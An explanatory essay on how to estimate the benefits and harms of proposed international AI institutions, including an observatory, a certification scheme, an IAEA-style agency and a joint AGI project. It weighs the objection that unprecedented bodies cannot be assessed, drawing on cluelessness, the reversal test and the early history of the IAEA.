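# Estimating the benefits and harms of new international AI institutions without precedent

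## What is being proposed and what counts as an effect

An international institution is a lasting arrangement among states with agreed rules. If it also has its own staff and decision-making organs, it is an international organisation. Examples are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets safety standards for air travel. Over the past decade, researchers, governments and AI companies have proposed dozens of new institutions for artificial intelligence, some with tasks or powers that no existing body has. Anyone deciding whether to found one would want to know how much good and harm it would do, and to whom. A new institution has no track record, so these estimates must rest on other evidence.

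### The decision in late 2026

On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risk management "within the next year", backed by independent oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support for countries that need help implementing these measures, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that the next day Guterres asked the Security Council for common baselines for frontier AI (the most capable systems) and common methods of verifying risks.

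The call for "independent oversight" leaves open what form the oversight would take. It might mean an agency with inspectors or a committee that reads whatever companies send it, and these would have very different effects.

Besides Guterres, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly in September, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called that same month for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body.

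The United States, where most of the leading developers are, opposes international control of AI. President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the country rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He repeated the point to Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, but reports of his wording differ. He opposed "any form of robust regulation" according to the Bloomberg text in Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), while Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) gives the word as "globalist" instead of "robust". Either wording would rule out a strong international regulator, but "robust" would also rule out strict domestic rules.

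The refusal has exceptions. In September the US and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, after the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. Both deals are bilateral, and neither creates an organisation. Xi also called at the Shenzhen talks for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

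Some of this could change soon. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Guterres leaves office at the end of that month, and the UN had not yet chosen his successor when he made his call. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls that choice critical. An AI agency that includes the United States is, for practical purposes, a different body from the same agency without it, so the effects of each need a separate estimate.

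### Four kinds of proposed body

*International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, sorts 49 proposals into seven models by function. These functions include building scientific consensus, enforcing standards, responding to emergencies and distributing benefits. Four kinds of body cover the range of proposals, from one that would only publish to one that would build AI systems itself.

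A scientific panel, usually modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), collects evidence and leaves decisions to states. In 2023 Geoff Mulgan and co-authors proposed a Global AI Observatory of this kind. It would keep a standardised database of AI incidents, a registry of crucial AI systems and a shared body of data. It would also run working groups on AI's impacts, help countries draft laws, and publish an annual report. None of these functions includes a power to compel. The UN already has a scientific panel on AI, and China has launched a World AI Cooperation Organization, so some of the less coercive kinds of institution already exist.

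Certification has more bite. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organisation that would certify countries, not companies or individual AI projects. It would work like this:

1. States agree on minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI. Military AI stays outside.
2. Each state's own regulator applies the standards to the firms on its territory.
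3. The organisation judges whether the state's oversight meets the standards, and certifies the country or declines to.
4. Participating states ban imports of goods whose supply chains embody AI from uncertified countries. They can also stop selling those countries specialised chips.

Trager and colleagues suggest making the bans in step 4 a condition of certification. This is clever because punishing a rule-breaker normally takes collective action, and each state hopes another will bear the burden. Under this rule, states would need collective action to avoid punishing. The organisation also would not need to send its own people into frontier labs, which should make the scheme easier for countries with secrets to accept, although it could monitor firms directly for states that want this. In Barbados, the French President, Emmanuel Macron, proposed a looser version, in which agreeing to the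 principles of the Paris Call for AI Security would be a condition of market access, as allAfrica reported.

An inspectorate would examine the AI industry itself. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency. Like the IAEA, it would have a double mandate to promote research and share benefits, and to develop safeguards and monitor compliance with them. It would grow in phases. National AI safety institutes would first evaluate frontier models and build up their existing network, and AI summits would then agree on safeguards. Monitoring would come next, followed by trial audits and inspections of data centres. The agency would monitor large training runs, the months of computation that produce a new model. Belfield uses a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations for extra scrutiny, which had emerged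 as a standard in regulation by 2024.

The agency's leverage would come from a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement. Only countries that comply with the agency's safeguards could import the most advanced AI chips, and a registry, chain-of-custody records and random audits would track where the chips went. The whole proposal depends on an assumption Belfield states openly, that progress in AI will keep requiring huge, visible, expensive concentrations of computing power. If better algorithms or training spread over many sites made those unnecessary, the case for the agency would be much weaker. People can check this assumption before the agency exists.

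A joint development project would carry out training runs itself rather than monitor other people's. Belfield sketches this too, as a public-private partnership for frontier AI led by the United States with its allies. It would start with a pilot, increase investment depending on the pilot's results, and absorb the remaining projects. Agreements with adversaries would come last. Belfield argues that such a project could be more legitimate, more secure and less prone to misuse than one led by a big technology company or a single state. It would have far more power than an inspector. If it absorbed the remaining projects, the partners would decide what the most capable systems are and who gets to use them, and there would be no rival allied project to compare their decisions with.

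### Novelty comes in degrees

A proposed institution can be new in its task, its powers, its membership, the technology it governs or the speed at which it has to start work, and ordinary in the other respects. Most proposals combine new and familiar features. The literature review partly treats "without precedent" as a yes-or-no property, since it separates proposals that follow the model of a past or existing institution from proposals for entirely novel models, such as "regulatory markets", in which private regulators would compete for business under government licence.

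| Proposed body | Where it has precedents | Where it is new |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI Observatory | Task and powers (the IPCC) | Speed; the subject changes between one annual report and the next |
| International AI Organisation | Setting standards and assessing states against them (ICAO, and the bodies for shipping and money laundering) | Import bans that reach any product with uncertified AI in its supply chain |
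| International AI Agency | Double mandate and inspections (the IAEA) | Inspecting computation; tying chip imports to compliance |
| Allied partnership | States owning a technical system together (the satellite consortium Intelsat) | Absorbing private competitors; control over the most capable technology of its kind |

AI chips should be easier to track than centrifuge parts if we judge by the number of manufacturers. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three companies, whereas the nuclear goods under international export controls each have between six and 59 manufacturers. Trained models are harder to control. Trager and colleagues note that running a system takes little computing power compared with building it, and that someone might copy a proprietary system against its maker's wishes, which can't be done with uranium. Experience with the IAEA therefore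 probably transfers better to controlling chips than to controlling models, and it gives less support to a proposal that depends on both than to one that depends only on chips.

The proposals' timelines differ widely and deserve more attention than they get. Guterres wants a framework within a year. Trager and colleagues want agreement on the structure of their organisation within six months of a summit, with the standards to follow. Belfield expects that building the agency and its companions "may take years or decades". Timing is a problem even for the observatory, on paper the least novel of the four. The review cites a critic named Roberts, who objects that the IPCC came after almost two decades of multilateral scientific assessments and that AI has had nothing comparable.

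The worry that the philosophers Nick Bostrom and William MacAskill have raised about untried institutions therefore applies much more to the allied partnership than to the observatory. For the bodies in between, past cases can inform estimates about the familiar parts of the design, and most of the guesswork is about the unfamiliar parts.

### An effect is a difference

Past cases help only if we know what the institutions changed. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former President of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the chemical weapons inspectorate, argue that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do so for AI. Even if the world did govern those risks, it still matters how much of the good result came from the institutions.

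The effect of an institution is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it (the counterfactual). For an existing institution, only what happened with it is on record. For a proposed one, neither outcome is, so estimating its effect means forecasting both and subtracting one from the other. Much of the uncertainty about AI, such as how fast it will improve, affects both forecasts and partly cancels out. Someone can therefore be very unsure how AI will turn out but somewhat less unsure whether inspections would improve the outcome.

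The counterfactual also includes the rules and arrangements that would exist without a new body. American technology executives agreed to a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety in September, according to The Express Tribune, and the US-China incident channel is on its way. Countries regulate AI at home, sometimes with effects abroad, and existing organisations extend their mandates to cover it. A new body gets credit only for what it adds to these efforts. If governments dropped useful efforts of their own because the new body seemed to be handling the problem, that loss would count against it.

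A new institution can be assessed by its output, outcome or impact. Output is what the body produces, such as standards, certificates and inspections. Outcome is how states and firms change their behaviour in response. Impact is the change in the underlying problem, for instance fewer serious accidents or less misuse. Most of Guterres's list consists of outputs. Output is easy to count and forecast, but output alone is weak evidence of a benefit, because a standard that every firm already meets changes nothing. People care about impact, but for rare catastrophes it is very hard to observe, because a decade without a disaster could result from a very good agency or from luck.

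An agreement's compliance rate can be much higher than its effect on behaviour. If 100 countries join an agreement to test frontier models before release and 90 comply, but 85 would have done the testing anyway, the agreement's effect is 5 percentage points. The other 85 points reflect who joined, because countries tend to sign agreements they were already planning to keep. This distortion is called the selection effect.

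Comparing members with non-members does not get rid of it. If 40% of non-members test their models, the gap between the groups is 50 points, and it breaks up as follows:

90 − 40 = (90 − 85) + (85 − 40) = 5 + 45

The agreement accounts for the 5. The 45 is a difference between two groups of countries that existed before anyone signed. In real data, nobody observes the 85, and most statistical work on treaties tries to estimate it indirectly. Selection can also bias the comparison in the other direction. If inspectors go mainly to the most suspected countries, those countries will look worse than the rest even when the inspections help.

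The importance of a five-point improvement depends on which countries it comes from. Fifteen countries were going to skip the tests, and the agreement led five of them to test. If one of those five is home to a leading AI developer, that country may account for nearly the whole reduction in risk. If none of them has a sizable developer, the outcome has improved but the impact is zero. Counting countries is a poor guide to impact because, according to Belfield, governance can focus on five to ten companies.

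To estimate the 90 and the 85 for a body that does not exist, people start from a reference class, a group of past cases similar enough to give a first estimate. The base rate is how often something happened within that class. For the International AI Agency, the class might be all treaties, the much smaller set of treaties with inspectors, or the IAEA alone. The class of all treaties has many cases, but most of them resemble the agency less than the IAEA does. No rule determines which class to use, so a careful estimator tries several and sees how much the estimates differ.

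It is easy to bias the reference class by accident. Guterres told the Security Council that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which he called "the technologies we trust most", earned public trust because governments held their makers to account, according to Xinhua. One candidate for his job has also used a nuclear comparison, calling for AI regulation "akin to nuclear weapons", in the words of Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). A list of the most trusted technologies contains only successes, so its base rate of success is 100%. A fair class would also include agencies that achieved little and treaties that failed in negotiation.

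### Benefits and harms for whom

Trager and colleagues write that their structure "benefits all states". That may be true in the long run and on average, but the import bans are meant to harm some states. A poor country without an AI regulator could lose foreign customers for anything it makes with AI until it sets one up, which is one reason to offer such countries monitoring as a service. A country with frontier labs faces a different risk. Trager and colleagues warn that other states may try to use a monitoring organisation to get the labs' technology, and the host country would lose what those states gained.

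Small states made their own proposals in Barbados. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said they often have no chance to give their views on rules that affect them, and agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, allAfrica reported. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). If a new body supplied the chips but did nothing for safety, some governments would consider it a success and others a waste of money.

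In Washington, the main worry is competition with China. Trump has warned that international governance could hold the United States back in that race, Hürriyet Daily News reported. An American official and a Chinese one could therefore agree on how much an inspectorate would slow development but disagree about whether the slowdown is a harm. Company leaders are also divided: The Express Tribune reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX called for a slowdown in September, while Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wanted to press ahead.

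A single net figure hides how the effects differ between parties. Suppose a testing requirement lowers the risk of a catastrophe for everyone but also delays a diagnostic tool by a year for clinics that have no doctor. Whether the net effect is positive depends on the weight given to each effect, and evidence about treaties cannot settle those weights. It is better to estimate the effects on each party separately and, if they are added up at all, to state the weights used.

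## The objection that an unprecedented institution cannot be assessed in advance

Some people think that the guesswork about unfamiliar parts is reason enough not to build a new institution. Another name for their argument is the terra incognita objection, from the Latin for unknown land. It has three premises:

1. The proposed body has no precedent.
2. Without a precedent, nobody can reliably estimate its effects.
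3. If nobody can reliably estimate a body's effects, governments should not create it.

A weaker form of the argument concludes with a burden of proof instead of a ban. Governments may create the institution if its supporters give strong enough reasons, but not if the reasons for and against are evenly balanced. Bostrom and MacAskill both count novelty against a proposal, and their views are closer to this weaker form.

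### Older roots

The objection is much older than AI. Edmund Burke, writing against the French Revolution in 1790, argued that institutions that have lasted for generations contain more practical wisdom than any one thinker's plan, so reformers should repair them rather than start again. In the 20th century, Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge a society runs on is scattered among millions of people, most of whom could not write it down, and that rules that have survived long use reflect some of it. Someone who designs an institution from scratch lacks that knowledge.

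Karl Popper, writing in the 1940s, worried less about novelty than about scale. He defended "piecemeal" reform, meaning small changes that people can check and correct, against plans to remake a whole society at once. On this view, a new institution is fine if it starts small enough for people to notice and fix its mistakes. In a 1936 paper, the sociologist Robert Merton listed reasons why purposeful action has unanticipated consequences, including ignorance, error and a pressing interest in the immediate result. But he also warned against assuming that unanticipated consequences are bad.

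Burke and Hayek would be suspicious of all four kinds of AI body to the extent that they are new, while Popper would be suspicious mainly of the joint development project.

### Bostrom's case for tested property law

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, argues in detail for relying on what people have already tried. He proposes that one or more companies develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what humans can, and sell shares to investors worldwide, including foreign governments and citizens of rival states. The host government, probably that of the United States, would regulate the companies and could stop them from releasing a dangerous product. In return, it would promise not to nationalise them, tax them punitively or force out foreign shareholders. Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo", since people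 can already buy shares in several of the firms involved.

One reason to prefer shareholder ownership to a new international project is that property law has a long record and a new treaty organisation has none. Bostrom cites the atomic energy agreements that Roosevelt and Churchill signed in 1943 and 1944, which included a commitment to full cooperation after the war unless both sides agreed to end it. In 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut the British off from technology they had helped to develop, and Britain had to recreate it at great expense. A treaty ratified by the Senate offers more assurance than those agreements did, but Congress can override it with a later statute, leaving the other side with no remedy in American courts. Property is better protected because the Fifth Amendment requires due process and just compensation when the government takes it, and foreign shareholders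 can sue. Bostrom lists exceptions, such as the cancelled gold clauses of the Great Depression and the losses of interned Japanese Americans, and argues that their rarity shows how strong the protection is.

This is decent evidence about whether the host country would break its promise to its partners, but little evidence about whether the company would build safe systems. The record also comes from companies of ordinary importance. Property law would come under unprecedented strain if, as Bostrom expects, AGI firms are more tempting targets for nationalisation than defence contractors because they might make enormous profits while employing few people.

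Some of the model's optional safeguards are also new. One, which has no track record in corporate law, is a remote kill switch for data centres. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message, and the data centres would keep running only while enough messages arrived.

Readers who commented on the paper raised further problems. One pointed out that property rights are weaker in China, the second most likely home of a leading AGI company. Bostrom replied that a Chinese version would by definition be one in which investors had reasonably reliable assurances. This keeps the definition consistent, but those assurances would be new, so the argument from long experience would not cover them. Another reader cited tobacco and fossil fuels as industries where profit led companies to act against the public interest. Bostrom answered that officials and charity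 executives misuse their positions too, and that a regulated company needs both its own approval and the government's to release a system, while a state project needs only the government's. A third reader, who had turned down an early chance to invest in Anthropic, objected to giving founders and early investors a windfall for work that had increased the risk of catastrophe. These complaints concern familiar faults of shareholder companies, and long experience with such companies makes their harms easier to predict, though not necessarily small.

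Bostrom does not claim great confidence in the model and concedes that a formal treaty could be more robust than property law in some ways. The two can also be combined, with a company first and a treaty later. Bostrom compares the model with projects patterned on the Manhattan Project, the physics laboratory CERN and the satellite consortium Intelsat, and predicts that an AI version of CERN would be slow to set up, hard to protect from spies and unattractive to existing AI companies. These are estimates of the effects of a body that has never existed. So Bostrom does not accept that such estimates are impossible, and treats the lack of testing as one disadvantage among several.

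### MacAskill's hesitations

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill tentatively calls an international project the most desirable feasible way to govern the transition to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). The main hesitations are that, compared with well-regulated private companies, such a project would be unusual and would risk bureaucracy, worse decisions, and concentration of power.

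The design is unusually concrete. Nine founding members would fund the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to train into a model or whether to release it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The United States could therefore block any major decision but would need five other founders to pass one. Each founder's leadership would have access to kill switches in the data centres, in case the United States tried to take over.

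MacAskill and Bostrom both know the Intelsat precedent well. Intelsat gave its member countries votes roughly in proportion to how much they invested in and used the system, and MacAskill borrows heavily from it. Bostrom thinks a treaty body like Intelsat would be slower to set up than a company and possibly less trustworthy. They disagree partly about how useful a satellite precedent is and partly about whether a race between companies is more dangerous than a badly run monopoly. Neither gives much support to the objection that a new institution can't be assessed in advance because it is new.

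### Whether the body really lacks a precedent

Most of the proposals reuse features of existing institutions. *International AI Institutions* lists more than 33 commonly cited examples of its seven models and another 22 that researchers have explored less. An article on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog about international law, argues that China's World AI Cooperation Organization can draw on four existing kinds of organisation. It uses the IAEA as an example without claiming that AI is similar to nuclear technology. On this view, a designer can borrow a way of organising oversight even when the technologies have little in common.

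The objector can fairly reply that familiar parts can behave differently in a new combination. Bostrom notes that the Soviet Union built a rival to Intelsat, Intersputnik, and that several other countries launched national or regional satellites. Anyone who disliked how Intelsat's owners voted could therefore go elsewhere, at least in principle. MacAskill's AGI project would use similar voting rules, but its members would ban frontier training elsewhere. The same countries would own shares in the project and decide whether to keep its competitors illegal. Intelsat's record is a reasonable guide to whether countries will accept weighted voting, but a poor guide to how it works when the voters also control the only legal supplier.

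A milder version of the objection accepts that AI needs international work but wants existing organisations to do it. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* recommends AI initiatives within existing UN agencies instead of a new organisation that lacks a specific mandate. Existing agencies have staff, rules and budgets that people understand, but frontier AI would still be a new task for them, and their staff were hired for other work. The objection to a body without a specific mandate also applies more to Guterres's call for "independent oversight" than to a detailed plan like Belfield's.

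A proposed body is unprecedented only in particular combinations of features, and an estimator has to find out which of those combinations the body's effects depend on.

### How much anyone can know

An estimate can also be reliable without being precise. People may know the direction of an effect but not its size. An import ban on goods from uncertified countries will almost certainly reduce what those countries export to the participating states, but nobody knows by how much. People may also know the limits of an effect. A Global AI Observatory with no power to compel anyone could waste its budget or mislead governments with a bad report, but it could not shut down a laboratory or hand one country control of the most capable models. Anyone can see before it opens that its limited powers make its possible direct harms smaller.

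Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of other international regimes to assess whether AI needs a central organisation. They found that efficiency and political power favour one, while the risk of a slow and brittle institution and the difficulty of getting states to participate count against it. An objector who cites these drawbacks must accept that history can inform predictions about a new institution. If the effects of a new body cannot be estimated, nobody has grounds to predict that it will be slow, brittle or tyrannical.

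Bostrom and Ord (2006) point out in *The Reversal Test* that nobody has a rigorous method for working out the odds that a marriage or a major social reform will do more good than harm in the long run. People still make such decisions, and some are wiser than others. If governments had to wait for reliable estimates of every long-run effect, they could not pass a major tax law.

The premise now applies only to the total effect. Someone can know that exports will fall and that inspectors will learn something about training runs without knowing whether the whole scheme is worth having. Judging that requires comparing a small change in the risk of a catastrophe with years of slower medical research, and this is where even well-informed people are most likely to be lost. Philosophers call this condition cluelessness.

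### Cluelessness

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that we have almost no idea whether any action will turn out for the best, because we can't foresee most of its consequences. Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), explains why this worry is hard to dismiss. Helping someone across the road delays other pedestrians by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and the delay is enough to change which child they conceive. That child's whole life, and everything it leads to, then depends partly on the decision to help.

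The unforeseen side effects of an action tend not to cancel out. Suppose an action has *n* independent side effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value. The expected size of the total, ignoring its sign, grows in proportion to the square root of *n*. For 10,000 side effects it is about 80 units, far more than a foreseen benefit of one unit. Nobody can therefore say with much more than 50% confidence which of two actions will have the better consequences.

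Greaves argues that unforeseeable effects don't matter much for deciding what to do, because decisions depend on expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability. Founding an AI agency could lead through a chain of accidents to a dictatorship in the 22nd century, but an equally plausible chain could start from not founding it. The two possibilities deserve equal probability, so they cancel out and the decision depends on the foreseeable effects.

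Lenman rejected this step because it relies on the principle of indifference, under which people give equal probability to possibilities when they have no evidence favouring one over another. Without restrictions, the principle leads to contradictions. If someone is about to take a book of unknown colour off a shelf, dividing the possibilities into "red" and "not red" gives red a probability of one half, while dividing them into ten colours gives it one tenth. Greaves agrees that the unrestricted principle is false but thinks giving up all reasoning of this kind would be an overreaction. People need such reasoning to say that a coin they know nothing about has a 50% chance of landing heads, and Greaves argues that medical statistics need something like it too. The two stories about the dictatorship mirror each other exactly, so this kind of reasoning seems safe there.

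Greaves thinks other cases are much harder, and calls them cases of complex cluelessness. In these cases, there are some reasons to think one action's less foreseeable effects will be systematically better than another's, other reasons to think they will be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Her example is a charity that gives out bednets against malaria. Saving children's lives affects population size, and there are serious arguments both for and against the view that the world has too many people. These arguments do not mirror each other, so we can't use the principle of indifference to cancel them out.

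Deciding whether to create a powerful AI body looks like a case of complex cluelessness. MacAskill's comparison of an international project with regulated private enterprise is an example. A monopoly could reduce racing and leave more time to deal with misalignment, where AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. It could also lead to abuse of power and less innovation. These reasons differ in kind, and there is no formula for how many months of extra safety research would justify a given risk of tyranny.

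Complex cluelessness does not make inaction the default, so it helps the objection less than it might seem to. On one description of such cluelessness, a reasonable person should hold a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. Suppose the project raises humanity's prospects by four points on some of these probabilities and lowers them by three on others. Greaves considers several rules for acting in this position, including two that treat founding and not founding the project alike. On a liberal rule, an option is permissible unless some alternative is better on every probability in the range, so both are permissible. On a restrictive rule, an option is permissible only if no alternative is better on any of them, so neither is permissible. Greaves also takes seriously the simpler answer that people should settle on one set of probabilities as best they can and act on it.

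*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. If so, cluelessness is a problem for every choice, including leaving AI to the companies that build it now. Greaves's argument at least removes the worry about butterfly effects for a body with limited powers. For a very powerful body, the debate supports the claim that nobody can reliably estimate the total effect, but it does not settle who should bear the burden of proof.

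### Who bears the burden of proof

Every international organisation was new once, including the IAEA and ICAO. A rule against creating bodies without a precedent would have prevented the first agency with nuclear inspectors, which people now want to use as a precedent for AI. This history is a strong argument against banning unprecedented institutions outright, but a weaker one against placing the burden of proof on their proponents, since the founders of those agencies may have met that burden. It also doesn't show whether the agencies did any good.

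Keeping the present institutions instead of creating a new one has no precedent either, because the conditions they operate in will change. No one has lived through the arrival of AI that can replace most human workers, with or without an international agency. Bostrom expects all governance arrangements to come under great strain as such AI approaches, because the stakes will be so high and conditions will change so fast.

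People who agree that caution should decide the matter disagree about what to be cautious of. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the precautionary principle in international law to the danger that AI poses to human survival, to argue that states have an obligation to regulate the technology. Under this principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a sufficient reason to delay action against a serious threat. The paper also cites a California bill directed at harms from models "not yet known to exist". On this approach, the lack of a precedent is a reason to be cautious about the technology.

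In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Thierer (2023) would put the burden of proof on regulators. Writing for the R Street Institute, an American think tank, Thierer wants a general freedom to develop AI and calls control through a global regulatory authority "both unwise and unlikely to work". Thierer argues that precaution does harm that is easy to overlook, by keeping products from appearing and people from learning through trial and error. Thierer also asks whether efforts to control AI risks could create even bigger ones, for instance by provoking hostility between nations or depriving people of technologies that would make them safer. But Thierer accepts that precaution may be necessary for some uses, such as pervasive automated policing with facial recognition.

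The rule "when in doubt, don't" can be applied consistently against either the agency or the AI system, with opposite results. Anyone who invokes it has to say which they mean. Lack of precedent doesn't settle the choice, because both are unprecedented.

### The reversal test

People who put the burden of proof on the new body may simply be attached to what they have. Experiments suggest that such attachment is common. Bostrom and Ord describe a study in which two groups of California electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other, chose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% preferred what they had and 5.7% preferred the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3% preferred what they had and 5.8% chose the more reliable option. It is unlikely that most customers in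 both groups happened to have the service that suited them best.

The reversal test is a way to look for this bias:

1. Someone thinks that increasing some quantity would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask whether decreasing it would also be bad.
3. If the answer is yes, they should explain why the present amount is better than a bit more or a bit less.
4. If they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

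The reasoning is that a quantity can take many values and only a few of them are local optima, where a small change in either direction makes things worse, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present value were one of them.

For AI, the quantity could be the amount of international oversight that the leading developers face. Someone who opposes more of it might also oppose abolishing the UN's scientific panel or the planned incident channel between the US and China, and would then need to explain why roughly the present level is right. Thierer supports constant communication between countries, informal norms and cooperation among professional bodies, but thinks that a regulator with real control would block useful research. This distinction between communication and control is a specific reason to stop at roughly the present level, rather than mere attachment to the familiar, though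 it may be mistaken.

Bostrom and Ord discuss other ways to pass the test. The cost of changing over might exceed the benefit, as it might if the United States adopted the metric system. It can also be prudent to leave things alone if the possible gains are small and the possible losses very large. But they insist that uncertainty alone is no reason to do so, since the results could also be much better than expected. Uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses are larger than the expected gains. Clarke (2016) argues that they missed another way to pass the test, and that it is useful in fewer situations than they thought.

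An extended version, the double reversal test, accounts for the burdens of making a change. In the original example, a poison in the water supply lowers everyone's intelligence, and people use a permanent gene therapy to restore it. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave people more intelligent than they were at the start. Hardly anyone would add new poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the therapy would have been good even without the poison.

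In an AI version of the test, companies become so secretive that national regulators can see only half of what they used to, and states send in international inspectors to restore the old level of oversight. Later the companies open up again. If people would then want to keep the inspectors, they have some reason to want them now. But a sensible person might send the inspectors home, because they cost money and could abuse their power. So the test is less decisive here than in the poisoned water case.

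Bostrom and Ord note that the test is also less conclusive for large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a local optimum than a narrow one. It is therefore a strong challenge to someone who opposes a few trial inspections only because they are new, but a weak one to someone who opposes replacing all private frontier development with a single project.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

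The objector's best remaining argument is that a central body would make mistakes harder to correct. If governments do nothing, several companies and national regulators and many researchers will still be at work, and when one gets something wrong, another can notice and do better. A central body removes some of these alternatives. It may also be hard to abolish, because its staff, its member governments and the firms it favours will all have reasons to keep it.

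Having many actors also adds risk, because any of them could make a mistake that nobody else can correct. Suppose that each of six developers has an independent 2% chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.98<sup>6</sup>, or about 11%. A single project would be safer only if its own chance were lower than that. A project with no rivals could spend more time on safety, but fewer outsiders would be able to point out its mistakes. Which of these effects is larger matters more than whether anyone has built such a project before.

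International bodies are also not obviously hard to undo. Bostrom's examples of broken agreements show how easily a powerful country can leave one. The worry that these bodies are hard to undo and the worry that they are easy to leave can both be true, for different countries. In 1946 the United States could abandon atomic cooperation and keep the results, but Britain could not. A country that joined a shared AI project but held neither the data centres nor the model would be in Britain's position. To guard against this, MacAskill proposes distributing encrypted parts of the model among the founders, so that no country could use it without the agreement of two thirds of them. He leaves open whether this would be technically feasible.

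A narrower objection remains. In *Design commitments for trustworthy technoprogressive governance* (2026), on the blog dw2, David Wood proposes that arrangements that would be extremely hard to challenge, reverse or escape should face "an exceptionally high burden of proof". Wood also wants the burden of showing that a technology is safe to rise with the size of the catastrophe it could cause. On this view, which is closer to Popper's than to Burke's, the burden depends on how much damage a mistake could do and whether anyone could repair it. Novelty still matters because it makes mistakes more likely, but it isn't enough reason to reject a proposal.

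The burden of proof is light for a Global AI Observatory, which governments could ignore or close. It is heavier for a certification scheme backed by import bans, since a poor country could lose export markets while it waited for others to correct an error. It is heavier still for an inspectorate that also controlled access to advanced chips, although its founders could start with trial inspections and add the chip controls later if those went well. It is heaviest for a joint international project that absorbs its competitors, a national project with a monopoly, and the version of Bostrom's model in which the government backs a single company and suppresses its rivals. That company would have ordinary shareholders and a familiar legal form, but it would be about as hard to undo as the joint project.

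Some designs try to answer this objection by scheduling a renegotiation. MacAskill's draft treaty is an interim arrangement, to be replaced within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. But MacAskill takes seriously a scenario in which the efficiency of AI algorithms improves 100,000-fold in one year. Renegotiation could then come several years after the project had built superintelligence, when a country that wanted different terms might have no bargaining power left. A review before the largest training runs would give members more choice.

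## The record of the International Atomic Energy Agency

Proposals for an AI inspectorate borrow heavily from the IAEA, which has nearly 70 years of history. That history is also evidence of how well people can predict what a new agency will do, because the IAEA's founders had a detailed plan and large parts of it never happened.

### What the founders expected

In December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that governments hand over some of their uranium and other fissile material (material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) to a new international agency. The agency would guard the material and supply it for medicine, agriculture and electricity. Eisenhower hoped this would also shrink the stockpiles available for bombs. His plan was less ambitious than the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for an international authority that would own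 or control every dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union had rejected the Baruch Plan.

The agency's statute, in force since July 1957, kept the idea of a custodian by allowing the agency to store nuclear material, supply it to members, and require states under its safeguards to deposit surplus plutonium. The United States offered 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that powers reactors and bombs, while the Soviet Union offered 50 kilograms and Britain 20. But the agency found hardly any customers, because uranium turned out to be plentiful and suppliers preferred to sell directly to buyers on their own terms. The agency eventually opened a fuel bank in Kazakhstan, which took its first delivery in 2019 and holds only about enough for one large reactor.

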